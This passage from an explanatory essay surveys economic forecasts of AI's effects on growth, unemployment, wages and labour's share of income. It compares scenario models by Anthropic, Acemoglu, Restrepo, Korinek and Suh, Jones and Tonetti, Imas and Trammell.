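In the model, AI barely speeds up the discovery of new ideas, whose stock ends only 0.6 percent higher in the extreme scenario. Growth could be much faster if AI improves itself. The model also assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one, although workers who lose a job and find another typically take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent. Its unemployment figures may be too high even if the loss of work is right, because it moves every displaced worker into unemployment, while real occupations also shrink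 as people retire, leave to study or never enter them.

The division between the two groups of workers is also crude. The paper counts nurses and teachers as knowledge workers, but Anthropic's web page presenting the model to the public, *What will our economic future look like?*, names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move to.

### Acemoglu's estimate and other low forecasts

Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It uses a simple rule:

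productivity gain ≈ share of tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks and raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the GDP gain from AI as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

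The Anthropic paper uses the same rule as a first approximation. In its modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the work and saves about 30 percent on each piece, and labour accounts for 60 percent of costs. Multiplying the three gives about 0.7 percent, which is roughly Acemoglu's estimate, reached in about half the time.

Acemoglu told Fortune (2024) that he could be wrong if AI became able to do far more than 4.6 percent of tasks, and it probably now can. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for tasks that make up 14 percent of the economy's work, though only about a tenth of the times they did those tasks. But Acemoglu's estimate is of the tasks firms will profitably hand over to AI, and he has barely changed it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu still expected AI to take on about 5 percent of tasks and add 1 to 1.5 percent to GDP. Acemoglu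 nevertheless signed a public statement by economists the following month.

The statement warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories. Someone with a low forecast of AI's economic effects could still sign the statement, since it describes what may happen.

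Official forecasts are also close to the modest scenario. The Congressional Budget Office expects long-run US growth of 1.7 percent a year, and the Federal Reserve's most optimistic projection is about 2.4 percent, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. The OECD estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, which would put those countries between the modest and substantial scenarios.

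In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5 percent. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

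### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a much starker forecast than these economists. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent.

The early end of that range has passed and the forecast has not come true. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in September 2026. In the ADP payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by far less than half.

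The late end of Amodei's forecast, 2030, is still possible. It matches the extreme scenario, in which overall unemployment reaches 11.9 percent and almost all of the damage comes after 2027. Low unemployment today is therefore weak evidence against his forecast. But unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent in the substantial scenario, so his forecast depends on something close to the most disruptive of his own company's scenarios. The model can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't distinguish junior from senior workers.

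### Why the forecasts differ so much

The largest single source of disagreement is how much firms will use AI. Combining the extreme scenario's abilities and savings with the modest scenario's level of use reduces the simple rule's productivity gain from 14 percent to about 5 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to improve very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume, according to *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026). The share of Ramp's business customers paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent, but firms that already pay for AI can still give it far more work.

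Economists also disagree about how much bottlenecks limit growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to this disagreement. He cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that puts the gain in output at only 4 percent by 2040. Jones also helped write the Anthropic scenarios, which shows how much the same economist's results can change with the assumptions.

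The elasticity across tasks determines whether the occupations most exposed to AI shrink. They must shrink if it is 0.5, but could grow if it is above 1, as it may be for software. Estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and some of Anthropic's reviewers doubted that these occupations would shrink.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the world ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. Moll argues that such growth would require AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, buyers to want all the new output, no major AI-related security disaster, and AI that automates research. He thinks that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own work to the whole economy. Imas is less sceptical about smaller gains. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on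 productivity?*, he wrote that these gains had begun to appear in revised national data.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. By contrast, Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and the public differ widely in what they expect AI to be able to do, but link the automation of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way. Better benchmarks could therefore narrow the gap between AI companies and the public, but would do less to settle the disagreement among economists.

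Data on actual AI use would help more in telling the scenarios apart. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had a part in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. In their projections, that share would reach roughly 2 percent at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.

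## What full automation would do to wages and to labour's share

Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, people do about 70 percent of all work in 2030. Nobody has data on an economy where machines can do all of it, so economists have to work out the effect on pay from theory. In most of their models, labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but the effect on wages differs from model to model.

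*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the simplest complete account of what full automation would do to wages and labour's share. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, built the model of new tasks with Acemoglu and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### Restrepo's argument

Restrepo's argument assumes that every kind of work can be replicated with a finite amount of compute and that the stock of compute grows without limit. He uses the term AGI for the knowledge of how to replicate all work. Even with AGI, people may still do a good deal of work, because compute used for one job can't be used for another at the same time. He counts the energy and machinery needed for physical work as part of compute. For work such as therapy, he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, an assumption many people will reject.

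Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples are food and energy production. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy expands.

In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work. If only people ran the power grid, for example, the rest of the economy would outgrow the grid as compute multiplied, and the price of running it would rise until it was worth using compute to do the job. People might keep working on the grid alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

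From then on, output follows a simple formula:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate the work people do, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. H is added to Q because human work saves compute. If a person does a job that would take a machine five units, those units can do something else, so the economy produces as much as if it had five more units. For simplicity, the formula leaves out supplementary work that machines never take over. That work adds a fixed amount to output.

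Suppose that all human work is worth 100 units of compute and that each unit produces 1 unit of output.

| Compute in machines | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Before AGI, output behaves more like a product of machines and labour than a sum. If output were the square root of their product, and labour received half of it, total wages would rise from 50 to about 500 over the same three rows, because each worker would have more machines to work with. When output is a sum, an extra machine does not raise wages.

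Each worker's wage equals the cost of the compute needed to replicate the hardest thing that worker can do. Supplementary jobs that machines never take over pay less than that, since firms would otherwise automate them too.

How soon this could matter depends on how much compute it takes to do a person's work. Restrepo cites estimates of the human brain's capacity that range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. On the lowest estimate, according to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could do the work of about 10 million brains, if software were as efficient as the brain. The number of chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, they would match 8 billion people in 2034, and the formula would give a labour share of 10 percent by late 2036. On the highest estimate, those dates would be 2042 and 2045. Both sets of dates assume that the software already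 exists for every job and that robots are as plentiful as chips, so they are closer to the earliest possible dates than to a forecast.

Total wages stay at 100 in the table only because the model assumes constant technology. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, the resulting technology multiplies all output, including the part that goes to workers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. With that estimate, compute growth of 30 percent a year would raise technology, and so wages, by about 10 percent a year. Output would grow by about 40 percent a year, so labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

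### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists answer fears of full automation with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, each machine can do only one thing at a time, so people can take the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest.

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines a gigaflop of compute that can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human keeps the job.

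The example also shows the most the doctor could earn. Anyone who wants an AI doctor has to outbid the engineering firm and pay $2,000 an hour. The human is a fifth as good, so nobody has a reason to pay them more than $400. If compute becomes so plentiful that the best remaining use of a gigaflop earns $20, the limit falls to $4, though the doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that someone who will accept a low enough wage can always find a job, but that this wage may be too low to buy food.

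Smith replies that AI's best use will never become worthless, because abundant AI would make society rich, and rich people would bid up the price of whatever AI does best. In Restrepo's model, this bidding eventually stops raising the value of compute. Doubling compute then only doubles output, so the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, A, and wages settle with it. Both can rise later if technology improves.

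Restrepo argues that people trading with machines would be like a small country trading with a far larger one. The larger country makes both goods, and its own costs set the price of each. The small country still gains from trade, but it has to accept those prices. People who expect humans and machines to specialise, as trading countries do, usually have in mind Ricardo's example of two countries of similar size.

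### A floor under total wages

Restrepo proves that AGI can't push total wages below their level before AGI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If total wages were 100 before AGI, a cross-section of 1 percent of all workers could move to a "no-AGI zone", work exactly as people did then, and produce 1. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they were earning less than 1, the move would raise total output. In an efficient market no such gain would remain, so these workers must already earn at least 1, and all workers together at least 100. Individual workers can still lose most of their pay.

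The argument breaks down if the zone needs something that the machines also need. Suppose that before AGI the 1 percent needed some land, and that of the 1 unit they produced, 0.7 went to wages and 0.3 to the landowner. After AGI, data centre operators offer 0.9 for the same land. Moving people into the zone now costs the rest of the economy 0.9 for the land plus the workers' wages. It follows only that wages and rent together come to at least 1, so wages could be as low as 0.1. If the operators offered 1 or more, there would be no wage floor.

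Restrepo accepts this but points out that wages and rents combined would still rise, and that people own the land. That helps those who own land. He also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm.

Smith's argument has the same weak point. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that good jobs for everyone are possible but not certain, and that they depend on limits that affect AI but not people, such as a shortage of chips. He thinks the economic danger of AI is that data centres take the land and energy that people need, and he now favours laws to prevent this. He thinks chips are currently the tighter limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed.

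Barnett, who later helped to found Mechanize, thinks limited land and energy will eventually outweigh better technology and push wages down. Technology can't improve forever, since productivity growth of 1 percent a year would multiply output per person by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. Once progress slows, adding machines to a fixed amount of land and energy lowers what each worker or machine adds to output. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence, but machines that need less energy than a person remove that limit. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

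The size of the effect depends on how much the economy relies on natural resources, which now receive less than 5 percent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If that share stayed at 5 percent, a hundredfold increase in both machines and workers would lower the wage by about 21 percent, and a millionfold increase would halve it. A few decades of ordinary technical progress would offset either loss. Crowding would lower wages much more if resources were hard to replace, because their share of income would then grow. But people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight, so energy use could grow a great deal before that happens. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years. For that nearer period, he relies more on the possibility that AIs multiply faster than the roads and factories they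 need.

### Horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers with the horses that tractors replaced. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains why comparative advantage did not save the horses.

Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with both should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

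Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. This wasn't enough to stop tractors from replacing horses, partly because horses also needed stables and people's time, which tractors did little to make cheaper. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960.

For most of the century before that, new machines had increased the demand for horses. By 1833 the railway had cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and freight had to get to and from the stations. Anyone extrapolating from that record in 1900 would have expected the next engine to create work for horses too. The record of new jobs for people is reassuring in the same way, but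 it has the same weakness, because every machine in that record could do only part of the work.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people are different:

- Engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI may be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, which leaves room to specialise.
- People can use new tools, and horses can't drive tractors.
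- People own the machines and will spend the proceeds partly on things that other people make.

In Restrepo's model, AI's lead also varies across kinds of work, yet the labour share still falls to zero once compute is plentiful. Uneven ability may therefore only delay that fall. The point about tools is stronger, but it depends on investors continuing to build tools for people. The point about spending depends on people's tastes and on who owns the machines. Tabarrok's own worst case is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence that takes over many jobs without making the economy much richer.

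Horses are still used where customers specifically want a horse, as in racing and riding. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has risen and fallen without approaching zero.

### Why wages could rise or fall

In an essay on the ambiguous effect of automation, Trammell takes up the common question of why anyone would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would be very valuable and its price would rise to match. The owner of the power plant would get rich, and the worker would not necessarily lose anything.

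The arrival of robots resembles immigration. If a country's population doubled with people just like the existing residents, and investors built enough extra homes, machines and factories, each worker would produce and earn as much as before. If the newcomers had different skills, existing workers as a group would gain from trading with them, though those who competed with them directly could lose. By the same reasoning, a first guess is that robots identical to workers would leave wages unchanged, while robots that are similar but not identical would raise them on average.

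In Trammell's analysis, the outcome depends on how closely machines resemble workers and on whether doubling all the people and machines doubles output.

| If all people and machines double, output | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles, because land is scarce | unclear | wages fall |
| exactly doubles | wages rise | unclear |
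| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Barnett commented under the essay that these conditions are almost the same as his own. Trammell agreed but worried more about capital moving from people's tools into robots, which the table leaves out.

In Trammell and Korinek's two-sector model, robots work alone in one sector, and people work with equipment in the other, where labour receives two thirds of the income. Investors put money where it earns most, so when robots improve, investors stop replacing some of the workers' equipment. If robots become four times as productive, equipment per worker falls to an eighth of its previous level and the wage halves, although the economy as a whole is richer and land is not scarce. Wages rise only if the technology that makes workers more productive improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If that technology improved by 2 percent a year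 and robots by 10 percent, wages would fall by about 3 percent a year.

This is also a problem for Restrepo's wage floor. The workers in his no-AGI zone need only their own skills, because his starting economy has no compute and his model includes no other equipment. A modern workforce that wanted to carry on as before would need trucks, hospitals and machine tools, and would have to pay as much for them as the same resources could earn if they were used to make robots.

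### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to full automation by dividing work into very small tasks, such as reading a page or judging a draft. They assume that these tasks differ in how much compute they require. In this framework, new jobs only combine old tasks in new ways. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for example, combines things people could already do. If machines can do all the small tasks, they can also do any new job.

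Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers. When machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those has 12.5 machines and each of the remaining 20 has five workers. Labour is scarcer, so a worker earns more than a machine. When machines can do about 91 tasks, every task has about 11 machines or 11 workers, and a worker earns the same as a machine. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy with these proportions, in which it is hard to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Wages rise rapidly until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent.

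Adding machines postpones this point, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Putting Korinek and Suh's parameter values into their formula gives the following long-run results when some tasks always remain for people:

| Share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after a collapse |

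Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, because plentiful machines do more of the work that limits output. Beyond that point wage growth falls, because there are too few machines to go round and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. The numbers depend on generous assumptions about how quickly capital can grow, but the rise and fall of wage growth doesn't.

If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh think such a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. In their simulations, when full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, AI automates a large part of the work quickly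 but leaves a long tail of tasks for people. Wages collapse at first and start rising again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

A scarce natural resource makes the outcome worse for workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, if such a resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even when automation continues at its traditional pace, and labour stops being scarcer than capital after about 25 years.

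The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below what workers would earn in an economy without machines. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model earn the same when machines can do everything as when machines can do nothing. Wages today are far above that level because machines do some of the work and people are scarce in the rest. Full automation would end that scarcity, and wages could lose the part that comes from it without falling below Restrepo's floor.

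Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's model can't show how far wages would fall. They fitted their equations to today's economy, then assumed that machines became perfect substitutes for labour while some parameters stayed fixed. Keeping different parameters fixed would fit today's data equally well but give a very different wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agrees, and their joint review repeats the criticism. The model is good evidence that wages can fall after a long rise, but poor evidence of where they would settle.

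### Two more hopeful results

Ray and Mookherjee show that the labour share can go to zero without any new technology, even if machines are poor substitutes for people in most industries. The result needs the same conditions as their model of invention. Among other things, every sector must be open to automation, robots must be able to make robots, and spending must not shift towards things humans make. If any condition fails, labour can keep a positive share. If they all hold, the result only requires that some households are patient enough to keep saving. Savers can keep buying machines, but each person has only their own labour to sell, so machines become cheaper relative to people and firms gradually use them in one occupation after another.

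Wages may still rise without limit in this model, provided that people remain much more productive than robots in some essential occupations, even when robots do nearly all the work, and that the cost of moving into those occupations stays within bounds. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse because no such occupations remain. The disagreement is about whether people could still add anything to a process that could run without them, and economic theory can't settle that.

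Autor and Kausik, in *Resolving the automation paradox*, expect more automation to raise average wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They prove that for any amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share that maximises wages. If labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages because the gain in output outweighs the fall in labour's share. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the American labour share, such as from 58.4 to about 57.8 percent of income, would raise wages by 2.4 percent.

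Even if this is right, it applies to the next step of automation, not the final one. A worker's wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so with a fixed amount of capital the wage must fall to zero as the labour share does. Wages would rise for a while and then fall, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

The estimate also depends on the unit used to measure capital. In its simplest version, with an elasticity of 1, the formula multiplies the labour share by the logarithm of capital per hour of work, then subtracts 1 to get the percentage gain in wages. With a labour share of 0.6, a gain of 2.4 percent corresponds to about $290 of capital per hour. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.29, and the formula gives a loss of 1.7 percent. The unit matters because the formula has to assume how productive a more automated method would be with very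 little capital, and measuring in single dollars amounts to one such assumption. This is much like the choice Trammell criticised in Korinek and Suh, and it leaves the size and even the direction of the effect uncertain.

### A smooth transition or a jagged one

The path to full automation matters to people working now. In Restrepo's model, that path depends on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply.

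Suppose a bookkeeper's hardest task is explaining the accounts to a business owner, and a machine needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of that work. If the software already exists and compute is the limit, with each unit able to earn $8 elsewhere, an hour of machine explanation costs $80, so the bookkeeper keeps the job at $40 an hour. As firms build more data centres, the price of compute falls to $4 and the machine costs the same as the bookkeeper. From then on, the wage follows the price of compute, with no sudden drop.

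If algorithms are the limit, compute costs only $2 a unit, but no software can explain the accounts. Machines have made the rest of bookkeeping cheap and plentiful, and the few people who can explain accounts earn $60 an hour. When the software arrives, a machine can do an hour of this work for $20, and the wage immediately drops to $20. In Restrepo's model, the wage for the last task in any occupation always drops suddenly like this when algorithms are the limit.

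When compute is the limit, the pay of workers as a group rises throughout, though wages in individual occupations fall at times as machines take over some of their tasks. The jagged path is much more unequal, because some people earn large temporary premiums while others suddenly lose their income. Nobody knows in advance who will be next, which makes retraining risky. Smith worries that comparative advantage could shift so quickly that medicine, for instance, would go from a human job to an AI job and back within a decade, after medical schools had already shrunk.

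Restrepo writes that both compute and algorithms could limit automation along the real path, and evidence from 2026 suggests the same. At list prices, the AI that OpenAI's researchers use would cost too much for most office work, which suggests that compute is the limit for some jobs. Algorithms seem to be the limit in designing evaluations and judging research, which models still do badly and which no amount of today's compute seems to fix. People who do such work may see their pay rise until models catch up, but they have the most to lose when that happens.

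## Which work might stay with people

Most models of full automation assume that machines can do all the work and that buyers don't care who does it, so labour's share of income goes to zero. But machines might never manage some essential task, or buyers or the law might require a person to do the work.

### Cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why haircuts and concerts keep getting more expensive even though barbers and musicians work much as they always have. Suppose a worker can make 10 shirts or give 10 haircuts in a day, and people want as many haircuts as shirts. Half the workers make shirts, and a haircut costs the same as a shirt. Then a machine lets each shirt maker produce 100 shirts a day. Barbers could now earn more by making shirts, so their customers have to pay them more, until a haircut costs as much as 10 shirts. Because people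 still want as many haircuts as shirts, 10 of every 11 workers now cut hair, and haircuts take 91 percent of all spending.

This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, is good for workers, because money and jobs move to the work machines can't do. It also limits growth. The machine raised the daily output of those 11 workers from 55 to 100 of each good. Even if shirts took no labour, output would reach only 110.

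Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of AI on the same idea. They call tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link and output is limited by the scarcest task. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while the output of every other task stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution across tasks of σ, below 1, total output changes by this factor:

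new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If s is 95 percent and σ is 0.3, this is 20 to the power 3/7, so even infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by only about 3.6.

| Share of GDP that machines do perfectly | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times as high | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
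| 33% (about half of all paid work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 across tasks. They reason that the elasticity between capital and labour, which recent studies put between 0.3 and 0.7, is an upper limit for the elasticity across tasks. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on that choice. The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks, as the shirt makers did when they became barbers, the gain would be larger, though still finite.

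The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing power became so plentiful that its price fell faster than its quantity grew. That may be changing. In a debate with Trammell and Imas on his podcast, Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better AI models have made each chip more useful.

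### When the last bottleneck goes

Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run paths. If people always have to do about 3 percent of tasks, the capital share eventually falls to zero, because machine output becomes almost free and all the money goes to the people who do the rest. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines take over the last task at some date, the capital share goes to 100 percent and growth explodes. On the middle path, some human task always remains but the human portion keeps shrinking towards nothing, and the capital share settles at around 36 percent, close to its present level.

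The claim that capital will take everything depends on the last few percent of tasks, and current data can't show what will happen to them. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, the three paths look the same for 75 years, and income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. When they assume that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

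Those dates rest on a weak measurement. To estimate how fast firms automated work in the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the estimated annual advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's critique, accepts much of the reasoning but predicts that automation will come earlier than even the fast simulation allows, bringing growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

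Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. These jobs are safe for different reasons. Electricians are safe only until a robot can do the work at a lower price, because customers don't care whether a person rewires their house. Baseball players are safe because fans want to watch people, even though a robot could already throw harder than any pitcher. But professional sport is not a bottleneck, since the economy would keep growing if baseball stopped.

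Firms would also have a strong reason to automate any task that people still do. Patel expects that firms will eventually organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. A person in that process would slow it down or make it less reliable, even if hiring them looked worthwhile on the wage alone. Trammell agreed that this could keep people from doing even a tenth of a job.

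### Paying for the human

For years, Starbucks has had the technology to make coffee with fewer people. It tried using more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with this example. He is an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, and he expects much of the economy to follow Starbucks. He calls this part of the economy the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, including nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy, hospitality, live performance and craft.

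Imas's argument relies on how spending changes as people get richer. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the best-off fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects everyone's spending to become more like that of the rich today.

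Status adds to this, because people's desire to have what others can't is never satisfied. In one of Imas's experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not buy it. In another, where people bid real money for art prints, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one, apparently because buyers assumed that an AI could always make another.

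Imas thinks labour's share may well fall, but not to zero. The sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about three in ten employees. That figure overstates the human premium, because most patients now pay for nurses and doctors whom no machine could replace. Imas describes a doctor's job in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. If that conversation takes ten minutes of each hour the doctor now works, patients will need a sixth as many doctors, unless they want longer conversations. He says that settling this requires data nobody has yet collected on how much more people would pay to keep a person in each part of a service.

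The existing evidence on whether people pay more for human-made work is mixed. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment with a market for games, games that AI made without human help did better than those by amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew who had made them. Labeling a game human-made did not raise what buyers would pay, nor did telling them that the money would go to its maker. The human producers had expected their games to do better. By contrast, *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites research in which a label naming a human author raised the value people put on an identical object. The results may differ because a print on a wall is a link to the person who made it, whereas people buy a game to play it. The premium for human-made work is probably real for some goods and close to zero for many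 others.

### Trammell's example of a rising labour share

A small premium could be enough to keep labour's share high. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell gives an example with two kinds of goods. K is the quantity of goods that machines make without any human help, and L is the quantity of human work that people buy for its own sake, such as concerts. A person's satisfaction is:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

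The satisfaction this person gets from machine goods and from human work levels off. Machine goods can provide at most 10 units and human work at most 1, so this person cares far more about machine goods.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human work. Spending on each is its price times its quantity. The number of people doesn't grow, so the amount of human work stays at 1 and spending on it is always 0.37 in these units.

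| Machine goods (K) | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

At K = 10 this person has nearly all the satisfaction that machine goods can give, so another unit is worth almost nothing. The labour share rises towards 100 percent because machines have become so productive.

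Human work is also a luxury in this example. With five units of machine goods per person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work. A person with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, and the share for very rich people approaches five sixths. Trammell thinks standard growth models leave out this possibility because they treat everything an economy makes as a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines. In reality, the number of robots might grow a hundredfold in a year while the number of ballet dancers stays the same.

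### Why the share may fall anyway

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. The example holds only if machine goods can never provide more than 10 units of satisfaction, but people keep inventing products that raise this limit. In a variant of the formula, the part for machine goods becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the limit and rises as new products appear. If N grows as fast as K, people never come close to being satisfied. The labour share is then 9 percent when K and N are both 10, 1 percent when both are 100, and 0.1 percent when both are 1,000.

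He illustrates this with Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people now spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy things that didn't exist then, such as cars and phones. Coca-Cola is a more recent example. The original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, although the company controls its supply and many people still prefer it. Its share fell because other firms kept inventing drinks good enough to take some of the spending.

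Human work has resisted substitution better than any brand of soda, but Trammell thinks this is mainly because nothing else could do what people do. Once machines can, only their human identity will set workers apart, and brands with strong identities have often lost ground. The entire US arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 percent.

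Limited time can also reduce demand for human services. An hour spent watching a human performer can't be spent on anything else, so if machine entertainment becomes much better, people may turn down the human version even when it is free. Trammell expects the same to happen to taxis, since passengers who prefer a driverless car would not switch to a human driver just because the ride was free. The same applies to meals and furniture, because appetite and space at home are limited.

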